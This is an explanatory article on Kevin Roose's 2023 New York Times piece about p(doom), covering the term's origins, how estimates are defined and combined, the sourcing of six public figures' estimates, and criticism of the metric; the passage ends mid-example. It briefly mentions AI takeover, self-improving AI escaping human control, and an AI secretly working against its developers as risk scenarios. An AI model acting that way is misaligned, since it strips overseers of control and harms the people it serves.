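# Kevin Roose's 2023 New York Times article on p(doom), "Silicon Valley Confronts a Grim New A.I. Metric"

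## The phrase p(doom) before December 2023, and what the article said

Kevin Roose, a technology columnist at The New York Times, published "Silicon Valley Confronts a Grim New A.I. Metric" in DealBook, the newspaper's business section, on 6 December 2023. The metric is p(doom), short for "probability of doom", which is a person's own estimate of the probability that artificial intelligence causes human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. Roose collected estimates from AI executives, researchers and a US regulator, and considered what the habit of sharing them meant. The phrase was then spreading from specialist forums into general news, and it has since spread much further. In September 2026, after the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned with a widely read post, the Axios article *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) described an online panic among people who had just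 learned that AI researchers routinely estimate the odds of human extinction.

### What the number means

In probability theory, p(X) stands for the probability of an event X. The probability that a coin lands heads or a driver has an accident can be estimated from past cases. There are no past cases of AI destroying humanity, so p(doom) has to be a subjective probability, a degree of belief stated as a number. As the online explainer *What is "p(doom)"?* points out, a p(doom) of 20 percent does not mean that doom has happened in a fifth of comparable situations. The word "doom" also does not imply that the catastrophe is inevitable. According to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a survey of AI dangers, there is no standard method for calculating p(doom). Each person weighs how soon powerful AI will arrive, how hard it is to make such systems pursue the goals their makers intend, how well governments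 will manage them, and what might go wrong. The resulting beliefs can be loosely held. The researcher Katja Grace once arrived at 19 percent after a long calculation in a talk, then told the audience not to listen to that very much because it might change the next day.

Philosophers and economists often measure how strongly people believe something by the bets they would accept. Someone who thinks an event is 20 percent likely should pay up to 20 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar if it happens. *How to define p(doom) and why it matters*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that this test doesn't work for an apocalypse. Anyone holding a winning ticket would be dead and unable to use the money, so we learn very little about people's beliefs from their willingness to buy one.

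A second difficulty is that "doom" can mean different outcomes. *Disambiguating Doom*, another LessWrong post, separates several: the death of billions of people, human extinction, and what the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined as an existential disaster, which either wipes out intelligent life that began on Earth or permanently and drastically reduces its potential. A war that killed billions but left survivors to rebuild would meet only the first description, while a world in which machines permanently ran everything and kept people comfortable might meet only the third. Even one person's estimates can differ widely depending on the outcome. In April 2023 Paul Christiano, a safety researcher formerly at OpenAI, gave about a 20 percent chance of an AI takeover and about a 50 percent chance that humanity would irreversibly spoil its future within ten years of building powerful AI.

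The phrase also doesn't specify a time horizon, the period that an estimate covers. Isaac King's *Stop talking about p(doom)* (2024) lists readings that range from the next five or ten years to the next two centuries. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus assumed a hundred years in his 2023 essay *p(doom)*. If the risk in each year stayed constant, a 10 percent chance over thirty years would grow to about 30 percent over a century (1 − 0.9^(100/30) ≈ 0.30), so two people could give those different figures and still agree about the risk.

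Many figures are also conditional estimates: they assume that something else happens first. The usual assumption is superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every field, and the notation for it is p(doom | superintelligence), where the vertical bar reads "given". The overall probability follows from the conditional ones:

p(doom) = p(superintelligence) × p(doom | superintelligence) + p(no superintelligence) × p(doom | no superintelligence)

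Suppose someone gives superintelligence a 50 percent chance this century, thinks it would end in doom 30 percent of the time, and sees no danger otherwise. Their conditional estimate is 30 percent, and their unconditional estimate is 15 percent. In conversation, they might call either number "my p(doom)." The same applies to estimates with more steps. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith broke the problem into six questions and estimated each. In 2023, someone at the campaign group PauseAI was building a web calculator that would work out visitors' p(doom) from sliders they set for each step.

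Marcus thought the unconditional probability of extinction was a less pressing question than p(catastrophe), the chance of an incident that kills one percent or more of the population. He found it hard to construct a realistic scenario in which every human dies, and proposed watching p(catastrophe) instead. He considered such an incident far more likely, and thought mediocre AI in careless or malicious hands could cause one without superintelligence.

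Aryeh Englander, a doctoral student whose dissertation was on such calculations, told Marcus that even a rough estimate matters where it would change a decision. A person with a very low p(doom) may see no reason to restrict AI progress on that account, and a person with a higher one will accept larger sacrifices to reduce the risk. The estimate therefore often doesn't need to be precise. If a government would adopt the same policy at any value between 10 and 90 percent, and every plausible estimate falls in that range, further analysis would not change the decision.

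### From LessWrong to the newspapers

The earliest known use of "p(doom)" is in a comment that the programmer Tim Tyler posted on 25 May 2009 on LessWrong, the main forum of the rationalist community, a loose movement of people interested in probability, clear reasoning and, from early on, the dangers of advanced AI. Tyler asked why p(doom) had been "so consistently overestimated" and suggested attention-seeking as one reason. His example was the astronomer Martin Rees, who had drawn attention by mentioning a probability of 0.5 in the book *Our Final Century*. By doom, Tyler meant the end of the world in general. Comments in the same thread made fun of the Doomsday Clock, the atomic scientists' symbol of nuclear danger, for having stood near midnight for half a century. It is uncertain whether Tyler coined the expression, and fourteen years later Marcus could not work out where it came from.

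People in and around that community kept asking each other the question, with or without the notation. In 2011 a LessWrong interviewer asked Shane Legg, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, who answered with a range of about 5 to 50 percent. The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord brought the practice to a wider readership with *The Precipice* (2020), which gave about a 1 in 10 chance that misaligned AI, meaning AI with goals its makers did not intend, would cause an existential catastrophe within a hundred years. Ord's figure was about 1 in 30 for engineered pandemics and about 1 in 1,000 for nuclear war. *Generative AI in Cybersecurity* (2024) reprints these numbers in a table as chances of human extinction, although Ord's category also includes disasters that people survive. The same table includes a survey of 738 AI experts, in which the median probability given to an "extremely bad (e.g.,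 human extinction)" long-run outcome was 5 percent.

More prominent researchers and executives spoke publicly about the risks of AI in 2023. In March, OpenAI released GPT-4, then its most capable language model. The same month, many researchers and business leaders signed an open letter calling for a six-month halt to large AI experiments so that governance and safety procedures could catch up. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) records that the halt never happened. Geoffrey Hinton, whose work on neural networks underlies modern AI, left Google at the start of May and began warning publicly about the technology. At a US Senate hearing that month, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said his worst fear was that the industry would "cause significant harm to the world". Then more than 350 AI experts and public figures signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI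 Safety, a research and advocacy organisation, which asked governments to treat the risk of extinction from AI as a priority on the scale of pandemics and nuclear war.

The expression p(doom) spread alongside those documents, though none of them relied on it. Marcus, who had testified at the same hearing, described a workshop in the San Francisco Bay Area where the icebreaker was to "say your name and give p(doom)". Englander called the term an in-joke of the field and a tongue-in-cheek shorthand for more careful ideas. In mid-July, Australia's ABC News published an explainer for general readers, saying in the headline that the question had started as "a dark in-joke" and could be among the most important facing humanity. The explainer included an estimate from Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of neural networks, who later appeared in Roose's article.

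Reference lists sometimes date a second explainer, Fast Company's *P(doom) is AI's latest apocalypse metric* (2023), to 12 July, probably because someone swapped the day and the month. It came out on 7 December, the day after the Times article, so only ABC's explainer came before Roose's article. Fast Company presented p(doom) as a scale from zero to 100 and mentioned a survey of AI engineers whose average score was 40. Also on 7 December, Business Insider's *What's your (p)doom?* (2023) quoted the Times and introduced p(doom), by then fourteen-year-old forum slang, as a new term that was "apparently sweeping the tech world".

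Business Insider wrote that a high p(doom) makes someone a "doomer", who thinks AI is developing too fast and too recklessly. The word's meaning was less settled among people who used it daily. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI #41* (2023), a newsletter from the week of Roose's article, quoted Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian organisation that studies AI risk. Bensinger complained that half the people in the argument took "doomer" to mean a p(doom) above 5 percent and the other half took it to mean above 95 percent, so both groups could misunderstand the many people at 20 or 40 percent.

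### Hard Fork and the OpenAI crisis

Before the article, Roose and the journalist Casey Newton had often asked guests for their p(doom) on Hard Fork, the New York Times technology podcast they host. Lina Khan, then chair of the Federal Trade Commission, the US agency for competition and consumer protection, appeared on the 10 November episode, *Personalized GPTs Are Here + F.T.C. Chair Lina Khan on A.I. Competition* (2023). She discussed the agency's approach to regulating AI and whether its tactics against large technology companies were working. Khan is also among the figures in Roose's article, which shows how far the question had spread beyond AI laboratories.

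A week after that episode, on 17 November, OpenAI's non-profit board, which controlled the business, removed Altman. Staff and investors revolted. During the upheaval the board appointed Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video-streaming company Twitch, as interim chief executive. Altman then returned. Shear had held the post for two and a half days, according to *Worldviews, altruism, and embracing variance* (2024), a Clearer Thinking podcast interview with him.

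By early December, the available evidence suggested that the affair arose from Altman's dealings with the board, rather than from the battle many onlookers had first seen between people who feared AI and people who wanted to build it faster. Mowshowitz, who sided with the board, relayed an account that Charles Duhigg had just published in The New Yorker. According to Duhigg's source, Altman had approached board members one by one about replacing their colleague Helen Toner, and some of them compared notes and concluded that he had misrepresented them to each other as supporters of the move. A person familiar with Altman's view conceded that he had been "ham-fisted" but denied that he had tried to manipulate anyone. Business Insider also reported that fear of AI was not the exact cause, but insisted that the tension between the two camps was real.

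Even so, the crisis gave p(doom) a practical importance that it had lacked as an icebreaker at workshops, because employees might now hold an estimate against a new boss. Shear had publicly given an estimate that reached 50 percent. Valuetainment, a media company that summarised Roose's article in 2024, reports that OpenAI staff feared he would hold back the company's progress, and that he played down his concerns to avoid looking like a doomer.

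### The article

Roose's article appeared about two weeks after Altman's return. In Valuetainment's account, it described p(doom) as a former inside joke among AI researchers online that had become a common topic in the technology industry and a popular icebreaker. Roose connected the change with the AI boom of 2023, when ChatGPT passed the bar exam and image generators won art competitions. Optimists gave numbers near zero, and the most pessimistic gave 90 percent or more. Many in Silicon Valley considered the number subjective and theoretical, though others accepted it as a guide for research and policy.

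The people Roose cited included Hinton, Bengio, Shear, Khan, the AI risk researcher Ajeya Cotra and Aaron Levie, chief executive of the cloud-storage company Box. Neither Valuetainment's nor Business Insider's account of the Times article mentions Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic. Roose may still have used Amodei's range of 10 to 25 percent, which Fast Company reported that week, on 7 December.

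Roose concluded that p(doom) could be treated as "a kind of Rorschach test". The statistic is supposed to be about AI, he wrote, but it "ultimately reveals more about how we feel about humans" and about their ability to use a powerful technology while keeping its risks in check. Levie's answer fits this reading well. Valuetainment puts his p(doom) at zero, and his explanation was about governments that might interfere too early in AI's development, which is a view about regulators more than about machines. Hinton's figure in the same account, 10 percent within thirty years, fits less well because it is an estimate of a specific outcome by a deadline. Someone who shared none of his feelings about humanity could still ask whether it was too high or too low.

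## Where each estimate came from

Several of the 2023 estimates were first spoken in interviews. Lina Khan gave hers on Hard Fork, Emmett Shear and Dario Amodei gave theirs to a technology investor with a podcast, and Yoshua Bengio's appeared in an ABC News explainer that July. Interviewers seldom settle what "doom" means or by when it would have to happen, so the wording of each exchange is the best guide to what the speaker was estimating.

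### Khan's answer on Hard Fork

Most of Khan's interview was about her work at the Federal Trade Commission, and she said she was grateful that risks of this kind were not her job. Roose and Newton kept p(doom) for their last question, asking her for the chance that AI "will kill us all". Khan first said that she leaned towards lower risk. Asked whether she was at zero, she answered, "Maybe like 15%."

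Taken literally, Khan's answer was an estimate of the chance that every human would die, the most extreme outcome that people call doom. She set no time horizon or conditions and gave no reasons. Her 15 percent also fits oddly with a leaning towards lower risk. The campaign group PauseAI lists such estimates alongside other dangers for comparison, and Khan's entry comes directly below one pull of the trigger in Russian roulette, which kills about 17 percent of the time. She may have meant that 15 percent was low compared with other people's estimates of 50 or 90. She may also have wanted a number clearly above zero and picked one on the spot.

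Khan's figure carries little weight as a forecast, because her expertise was in competition and consumer protection and she had already said that these risks were someone else's responsibility. It is better evidence about opinion in Washington, since it shows that the head of a US agency declined to say zero when given the chance.

### Shear and Amodei on The Logan Bartlett Show

Shear's and Amodei's ranges both come from Logan Bartlett's weekly podcast, on which he interviews founders and executives. Bartlett invests in software companies at the venture capital firm Redpoint Ventures.

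When OpenAI made Shear interim chief executive in November 2023, journalists went back to his interview and disagreed about its date. Zahn (2023), in *What to know about new OpenAI interim CEO Emmett Shear*, placed it in July, and BGR's *OpenAI's new CEO Emmett Shear* (2023) placed it in June. June is correct, since The Logan Bartlett Show released *Emmett Shear (Co-Founder, Twitch)* (2023) on 16 June, five months before Shear had any role at OpenAI. The interview was mainly about Twitch. According to the episode notes, the chapter on his AI concerns begins an hour and 44 minutes in and lasts less than 19 minutes, and the next chapter is called "Being a techno optimist".

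According to Zahn, Shear put the chance of a massive AI-related disaster at between 5 and 50 percent and called this the "probability of doom". 404 Media's *Emmett Shear* described the same range as the chance of an "AI-induced apocalypse". Readers could understand the estimate quite differently depending on which description they saw, because a massive disaster could leave most people alive, while "apocalypse" suggests that most would die.

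Shear argued, as BGR reported it, that AI might become able to design AI. Each system could then build a successor that was more capable, including at designing AI, until people had no hope of reining the process in. "Intelligence is power," Shear said, and humans dominate the planet "pretty much entirely because we're smarter than the other creatures now". By the same reasoning, an AI that had improved itself far beyond human ability would have the kind of advantage over people that people have over other animals.

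The argument needs two more premises to lead to doom. The improvement has to continue well past the human level, without running short of computing power, data or ideas, and the resulting system has to pursue goals that conflict with human survival. Humans have wiped out some species and protected others, depending largely on what humans wanted. Shear's reasoning therefore explains why he thought self-improving AI was dangerous, but it doesn't produce a number. He was also less certain than the best-known pessimist in the field, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. AIPressRoom's *OpenAI's New CEO Said Something Terrifying a Few Months Ago* presented Shear as a follower of Yudkowsky's argument, but quoted him describing Yudkowsky's view as "we're all doomed for sure". Shear's own estimate went as low as 5 percent, so he didn't share that view.

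Bartlett also raised Paul Christiano's estimates, including a 22 percent chance of an AI takeover. Shear replied, in cruder language, that this should frighten people badly. His own estimate ranged from 5 to 50 percent, and he found the risk alarming anywhere in that range. He later wrote on X that the conversation "more or less captures my high level beliefs around AI". In a LessWrong post, *OpenAI's Interim CEO's views on AI x-risk*, Cirstea (2023) linked to the same part of the interview and called Shear's views surprisingly nuanced, including by comparison with Sam Altman's.

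Shear's range of 5 to 50 percent is awkward to use when a calculation or bet needs a single number, because its top is ten times its bottom. Treating every value in the range as equally likely gives an average of 27.5 percent. The geometric mean, which is as many times larger than 5 as it is smaller than 50, is about 16 percent (√(5 × 50) ≈ 15.8). Shear chose neither, so anyone who lists a single figure for him has chosen it themselves.

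Amodei's interview followed on 6 October, in the Logan Bartlett Show's *Dario Amodei's (CEO, Anthropic) AI Predictions Through 2030* (2023). Bartlett came to the probability of catastrophe about eleven minutes before the end of the 109-minute episode. Amodei answered that the chance of something going "really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization" might be 10 to 25 percent. Newcomer's *AI Kills Us All (with Daniel H. Wilson)* (2023) quotes this wording, as does NewsBusters' *Ex-ChatGPT Researcher* (2023), which also gives the date. IBTimes UK, writing in the week before the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in early November, dated the interview to "last week", which is about a fortnight too late.

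These reports trace the range to Bartlett's show, not Hard Fork. Redpoint also released the conversation on a second podcast, Unsupervised Learning, as *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei on the Future of AGI* (the full title ends with "AI Doom Chances"). A listener could hear both and mistake the one answer for two separate statements.

Amodei's estimate of 10 to 25 percent covered more than the loss of control over an AI system. In the passage that IBTimes UK quotes, he put the risk of "something going wrong with the model itself" alongside misuse by people, organisations or nation states, and the possibility that AI would cause conflict among them. He also gave a 75 to 90 percent chance that "this technology is developed and everything goes fine". Together the two ranges account for 100 percent, so the lower one has to cover every way in which things might go badly wrong.

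This matters for anyone who takes p(doom) to mean the chance that machines escape human control. Amodei didn't break down his estimate by cause, but if half of the danger came from the model itself, and the causes didn't overlap, the estimate for that part alone would be 5 to 12.5 percent. A catastrophe on the scale of civilisation also doesn't have to kill everyone, although NewsBusters described the top of his range as a one-in-four chance of "wiping out humanity".

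Amodei's two ranges add up to 100 percent, which leaves no room for the possibility that nobody builds the technology. He was either treating its arrival as close to certain or giving an estimate conditional on it. In 2023 the difference would have been small for someone running a company that was trying to build it. He set no deadline. By September 2025, according to Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025), he was giving a single figure of 25 percent, the top of his earlier range.

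### Hinton's condition and Bengio's calculation

Geoffrey Hinton's estimate is harder to trace to one occasion, but it is the most precisely defined of the group. An early version of PauseAI's *List of p(doom) values* describes it as a 10 percent chance of human extinction in the next thirty years if AI is unregulated. Valuetainment's summary of Roose's article gives the same percentage and time horizon.

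Another version of the list, also from PauseAI, gives the horizon as twenty years and leaves out the condition. If the risk is the same every year, 10 percent over thirty years means about 0.35 percent a year, while 10 percent over twenty years means about 0.53 percent, or half as much again. Over a century, the total risk at the higher rate would be roughly 41 percent rather than 30. Thirty years is better supported, since it appears in both the early list and the account of the Times article.

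Hinton's condition that AI goes unregulated matters as much as his deadline. Someone who accepted his 10 percent but thought governments might regulate AI and reduce the risk would have a lower overall estimate.

It is also unclear how much regulation would make the condition false. IBTimes UK noted in its article on Amodei that in 2023 the British government was preparing to hold AI companies to five principles without passing a new law, while the European Union had set out a more centralised system that classed some kinds of AI as high risk. Readers could disagree about whether the British approach counts as regulation, and therefore about whether Hinton's number applied to Britain.

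Hinton's 10 percent was not unusual in his field. In the 2022 survey of 738 researchers whose median answer was 5 percent, 48 percent of respondents put the chance of an "extremely bad" outcome at 10 percent or more, according to *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, a page on If Anyone Builds It, the website of a book Yudkowsky co-wrote. The survey question had no thirty-year limit, so the comparison with Hinton's estimate is loose.

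Bengio is the only one of the six whose figure came with numerical inputs. "I got around, like, 20 percent probability that it turns out catastrophic," he said in mid-2023. The longer quotation at If Anyone Builds It shows that he had reached the estimate recently and reluctantly. He said he had spent a few weeks asking people to "give me arguments, convince me that we shouldn't worry", because he would be much happier if they could, and nobody had yet succeeded.

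ABC News reported that he had reached the figure from several inputs and named two of them. He thought there was a 50 percent chance that AI would reach human-level abilities within a decade. He also thought it more than 50 percent likely that AI itself, or people using it, would then turn the technology against humanity at scale. The obvious way to combine them is to multiply:

p(human-level AI within a decade) × p(turned against humanity | human-level AI) > 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25

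Multiplying the two inputs gives more than 25 percent, but Bengio said about 20. To get 20 percent from these inputs alone, the second would have to be 40 percent, which contradicts the statement that it was above 50.

The likeliest explanation is a third input that ABC did not spell out. Turning a technology against humanity is not the same as succeeding. Defenders might stop the attack, or it might do great damage and still fall short of catastrophe. If the second input were exactly 50 percent and such an attempt ended in catastrophe 80 percent of the time, the answer would be 20 percent:

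0.5 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.20

If the second input were 60 percent instead of 50, the third would have to be about 67 percent. It would be lower still if Bengio was also counting AI that arrives after the first ten years. If human-level AI is certain to come eventually and is equally dangerous whenever it does, the first input rises from 50 percent to 100. With the second input at 50 percent, an attempt would then need to end in catastrophe only 40 percent of the time to give the same total (1 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20).

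A simpler possibility is that Bengio rounded. People say "around, like" when they are giving an impression, and he may have adjusted the product downwards because he didn't fully trust his inputs. A gap of five points or so is small compared with the uncertainty in a 50 percent guess about when human-level AI will arrive. The inputs are still useful because a critic can dispute them individually. Someone who thought human-level AI had only a 10 percent chance of arriving within the decade could keep the rest of Bengio's reasoning and get a figure of about 4 percent.

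The decade in Bengio's estimate refers to the arrival of human-level AI, and he put no date on the catastrophe. Like Amodei, he included harm done by people as well as by machines.

### Levie's near-zero estimate

Aaron Levie's figure comes from Roose's article. Valuetainment gives it as zero, although "near zero" is the safer description. The difference matters because Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability when new evidence arrives, multiplies the old probability by a factor that reflects the evidence, and zero multiplied by anything remains zero. Someone whose estimate was truly zero could therefore never raise it, whatever an AI system did, while someone at one in a thousand could. If doom means that everyone dies, a one-in-a-thousand chance of it is also an expected loss of eight million of the eight billion people alive.

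Levie's worry about governments stepping in too early explains his priorities, but it isn't an argument that AI is safe. Early regulation could be harmless or a serious mistake whether the chance of extinction is zero or 10 percent. Hinton's 10 percent estimate was for a future without regulation, while Levie feared that regulation would come too soon. They could disagree completely about regulation without having estimated the same thing.

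### The six estimates side by side

Different time horizons could fully explain why Khan's estimate was 15 percent and Hinton's was 10, even though she leaned towards lower risk and he had left Google to warn about the technology. If the yearly risk is constant, Hinton's figure implies 0.35 percent a year, and the total passes 15 percent after about 46 years. Someone who agreed with Hinton exactly but was thinking of the next half-century could have given Khan's answer.

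Amodei's and Bengio's estimates are the most comparable. Both men meant catastrophe in a broad sense, counted misuse, and set no date for the disaster, so the overlap between Bengio's 20 percent and Amodei's range is meaningful. Shear's range is so wide that it contains every other estimate except Levie's and fits almost any view except confidence that catastrophe will or won't happen. An average of the six estimates would have no clear meaning because it would mix extinction with lesser disasters, and a thirty-year period with no time limit.

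| Person | Estimate | Occasion | Outcome | Time horizon | Condition or reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lina Khan | About 15% | Hard Fork, 10 November 2023 | AI "will kill us all" | None given | None given |
| Emmett Shear | 5–50% | The Logan Bartlett Show, 16 June 2023 | A massive AI-related disaster | None given | AI that improves itself could escape human control, and intelligence is power |
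| Dario Amodei | 10–25% | The Logan Bartlett Show, 6 October 2023 | Catastrophe on the scale of human civilisation | None given | Combines failures of the model, misuse and conflict |
| Geoffrey Hinton | 10% | Cited in 2023; original occasion unclear | Human extinction | Thirty years | Assumes that AI is unregulated |
| Yoshua Bengio | About 20% | ABC News, July 2023 | "Catastrophic" result | A decade for human-level AI; none for the catastrophe | 50% chance of human-level AI, and a more than 50% chance that it is turned against humanity |
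| Aaron Levie | Near zero | Roose's article, 6 December 2023 | Doom, not further defined | None given | Worried more about governments interfering too early |

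## How the figures were repeated and criticised

### What the retellings left out

Emmett Shear's estimate was a range of 5 to 50 percent. In February 2024 the news site Breitbart reported it as a "50 percent estimate", and Valuetainment wrote that Shear had put his p(doom) "as high as 50 percent". Valuetainment's wording is accurate, but neither outlet mentioned the lower figure of 5 percent, so readers could easily have concluded that Shear thought doom was as likely as survival.

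Valuetainment also left out Geoffrey Hinton's condition that AI goes unregulated, so his warning about that scenario read as a forecast of what will happen.

Levin, in *The doom scale*, describes a San Francisco house party where people asked each other for their p(doom) as small talk. A product manager there said that Dario Amodei was "between 10-50", a wider range than the 10 to 25 percent Amodei had given.

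The units of a p(doom) figure can also be unclear. Business Insider told readers that p(doom) is a score out of 100, on which 5 means a 5 percent chance, and its writer then gave a personal score of "maybe 0.05". That is one chance in 2,000 on the article's scale, but one in 20 on the zero-to-one scale that mathematicians usually use for probabilities. The article was light-hearted and the writer may have meant either, but anyone copying the number into a list would have to guess, and a wrong guess would be out by a factor of 100.

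The fullest collection of these figures is a table in a volunteer-edited online encyclopedia, but its dates are unreliable. It gives no dates for Lina Khan, Shear, Kevin Roose (5 to 15 percent) or Casey Newton (5 percent). Amodei's 10 to 25 percent is dated September 2025 and linked to a news report that gives 25 percent, probably because an editor added a newer citation without changing the old number. Shane Legg's 5 to 50 percent is dated May 2025, when someone last opened the source. Legg gave that answer in 2011, so a reader using the table to see how opinion has changed would place it fourteen years too late.

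The research paper *The AI Risk Spectrum* also cites the encyclopedia and PauseAI's list for the range of expert opinion. It reports a survey average of 14.4 percent as "extinction risk", although the survey question also covered permanent and severe disempowerment.

Some sources repeat the figures along with the outcomes they refer to. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) quotes Amodei's own description of the outcome with his range. AI Impacts, a research group that surveys AI experts, keeps a list that gives the outcome and any condition beside each number. Toby Ord has two entries, one of which would be lost in a table with one number per person. They are the 1 in 10 from *The Precipice* and 20 percent for humanity failing to survive in charge of its own future, if something more intelligent than people arrives this century.

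### Whether the article popularised the term

The general press was using "p(doom)" five months before Roose's article. In *The 'existential danger' from AI isn't like an atomic bomb*, which Fortune republished on 7 July, Eisikovits (2023) wrote that executives and safety researchers had been offering p(doom) predictions "for the past few months". Eisikovits, a philosopher, mentioned the term to argue that the fears behind it were overblown. ABC News published *AI's dark in-joke* (2023) a week later.

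The Times article led Business Insider to take up the term the next day. Later uses are harder to trace to any one source. In 2024 the Australian rock band King Gizzard & the Lizard Wizard launched a label called p(doom) Records. In spring 2025 Helen Choi, of the University of Southern California's engineering school, presented an assignment called *What's your p(doom)?*, in which students calculated and defended their own estimates. Doom could include social or economic collapse, a much broader outcome than most people in Roose's article had in mind. That August, Wong (2025) looked back on the same period in *The AI Doomers Are Getting Doomier*, for The Atlantic. Wong wrote that asking for someone's p(doom) had become "almost common" inside and even outside Silicon Valley, and gave Khan's 15 percent as the example.

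In September 2026, Axios described the debate as having been "esoteric" until that week, when Jacob Coxon's resignation post drew more than 110 million views. Roose's article probably helped p(doom) reach business readers and gave later writers a convenient set of famous names. The term had already appeared in the press, though, and most of the public seems to have learned of it almost three years after the article, if at all.

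### Undefined doom

Isaac King's *Stop talking about p(doom)*, posted in January 2024, called the term "actively harmful" to discussion of the risk, partly because people who give different numbers can't tell what they disagree about. They may disagree about whether language models can lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI, or AI that matches people at most tasks), how quickly AGI would become superintelligence, or how hard a superintelligence would be to control.

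People who agree can also appear to disagree, as a reader showed in the comments with an imaginary conversation. Alice gives a p(doom) of 90 percent, meaning the chance that humanity will lose control of its future, while Bob gives 5 percent, meaning the chance that everyone will die. Both expect humanity to lose control, but Alice wrongly concludes that Bob thinks this is unlikely. A later critic on LessWrong reported meeting people who thought AI might kill 99.999 percent of humanity (leaving about 80,000 survivors) and still put their p(doom) near zero, because the AI would keep some people alive.

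The usual reply is that speakers can say what they mean. Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, did so in September 2026 when he put the chance of human extinction within the next decade at over 10 percent. Others have pointed out that the distinctions sometimes matter little. In a reply to *Stop talking about p(doom)* on a second forum, one reader noted that if AI went very quickly from human level to overwhelming power, nearly all the danger would fall in the first few years after AGI, so a ten-year estimate starting from AGI would be almost the same as one with no deadline. The reader added that people now worry about a wider range of threats, including slower ones. Another reader suggested that someone who thinks today's language models will not lead to AGI, but that real AGI would be hard to control, could consistently give a low number for 2030 and a high one for 2100.

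In the LessWrong discussion *Yudkowsky on "Don't use p(doom)"*, one participant defended making rough predictions of an AI takeover, which they used in their work. They constantly considered the risk under particular assumptions, such as an AI secretly working against its developers or a responsible company having a three-year lead. Even so, their biggest complaint about p(doom) was that the term could refer to several different events.

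In conversation, a listener can ask what the number means, but the definition is often left out when someone copies the number into a list. Klainerman (2026) avoided this in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* by recording what each speaker had assumed. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the chance of extinction at about 50 percent and gave no time horizon in the statement cited. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70 percent within three years, assuming no regulation or coordinated slowdown.

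### False precision

The Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* objects to the numbers even when people define them well. It compares them with the work of John Graunt, a London merchant who used parish death records in 1662 to calculate that about 36 of every 100 children born in the city died before the age of six. Anyone could check his calculation and use later records to show that it was wrong. A p(doom) of 30 percent has no comparable test, because it leaves a 70 percent chance that AI goes well, so the forecaster can claim to have been right either way.

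Graunt also had a reference class, a set of similar cases from which to calculate a rate. For an event without precedent, people can choose comparisons that give very different answers. They might see AI as one more new technology that could go wrong, or as a rare change in which kind of intelligence dominates the planet. The essay finds no principled way to choose between these comparisons.

One reply is that some forecasters have earned trust. If a person gives hundreds of events a 17 percent chance and about 17 percent of them happen, there is reason to take that person's next estimate seriously. The Cosmos Institute answers that forecasters build these records on short-term questions with many precedents, so success in predicting elections is little evidence of an ability to predict extinction. It also says that people treat p(doom) as a rough guess when challenged, then use it to calculate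 how to spend large sums. It points out that governments prepare for pandemics without first agreeing on how likely the next one is.

A commenter on King's post thought the numbers were accurate to within a factor of ten at best. Another reader applied that factor to the odds, which avoids probabilities above 100 percent. A probability of 10 percent means odds of 1 to 9. Odds ten times higher are 10 to 9, or about 53 percent, and odds ten times lower are 1 to 90, or about 1 percent. On that view, an estimate of 10 percent means only that doom is neither negligible nor very likely.

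Liron Shapira, who hosts the interview show Doom Debates and regularly asks guests for their p(doom), thinks even a rough estimate is useful. More than a third of his guests either reject the question or give an answer far outside the range of 10 to 90 percent. He concedes that if everyone agreed on that range, arguing over 30 or 70 percent would be a waste of time. He found a debate between the physicist Max Tegmark and the policy analyst Dean Ball much clearer once Tegmark had said over 90 percent and Ball under 0.1 percent, because their disagreements about policy followed from those beliefs.

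Shapira's defence supports sorting the estimates into broad bands, a coarser use of the numbers than in most lists. In Roose's article, this would separate Aaron Levie, who was near zero, from the other five, whose estimates all fall within or overlap the middle band. The difference between Khan's 15 percent and Yoshua Bengio's 20 percent would not be meaningful.

Some p(doom) estimates can be tested, so the Cosmos Institute overstates its case when it treats them all as beyond correction. Suppose one forecaster gives doom a 90 percent chance by 2030 and another gives it 10 percent. If people are still here in 2031, the first had given that result a 10 percent chance and the second 90, so the evidence favours the second forecaster by nine to one. The test works only if people survive to score it and the forecast has a deadline. Khan, Shear and Amodei didn't give one, so the passage of time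 alone can't count against their estimates. King's complaint about missing time horizons is therefore about substance as well as wording.

### The number as a badge

King also thought that p(doom) had become a shibboleth, a phrase that shows which group a speaker belongs to, and that some people gave high numbers to fit in. If Anyone Builds It similarly criticises the exchange of numbers in Silicon Valley, comparing it to trading baseball cards. It argues that even a 5 percent chance of killing everyone should cause extreme alarm, and that people forget this once the numbers become party talk. One researcher at Levin's party had a p(doom) of around 60 percent and had bought a Tesla that week. The product manager wondered whether the researcher believed his own estimate.

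A commenter replied to King that believing AI might kill everyone makes a person stand out far more than the phrase does, so dropping "p(doom)" would change little. Another defence is that asking for a number reveals views that people otherwise hide. Some safety researchers seem cheerful and say only that the risk is "high", as a climate scientist might say about climate change, but when asked for their p(doom), they may reveal that they expect most people to die. Zvi Mowshowitz has argued that the phrase is catchy enough to make people think about a danger they would otherwise ignore.

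King expected explicit probabilities to put off the general public because they sound strange and make a strange claim easier to dismiss. In September 2026, however, Axios reported that many people outside the laboratories heard a 10 percent estimate as a safety alarm, as if Boeing's head of safety had announced a one-in-ten chance that the next generation of aircraft would end in catastrophe. Inside a laboratory, the same figure can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty. The number got people's attention, but they may have taken it as more exact than its speakers intended.

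### Cotra's remark about safety efforts

In Roose's article, the AI risk researcher Ajeya Cotra said that people's estimates differ partly because they disagree about what will be done to make AI safe. Two people could therefore agree about how dangerous the technology is and still give very different estimates.

Suppose both think doom has a 3 percent chance if the world makes strong safety efforts and a 95 percent chance if it doesn't. Each person's overall estimate is then:

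p(doom) = p(strong efforts) × 0.03 + p(no strong efforts) × 0.95

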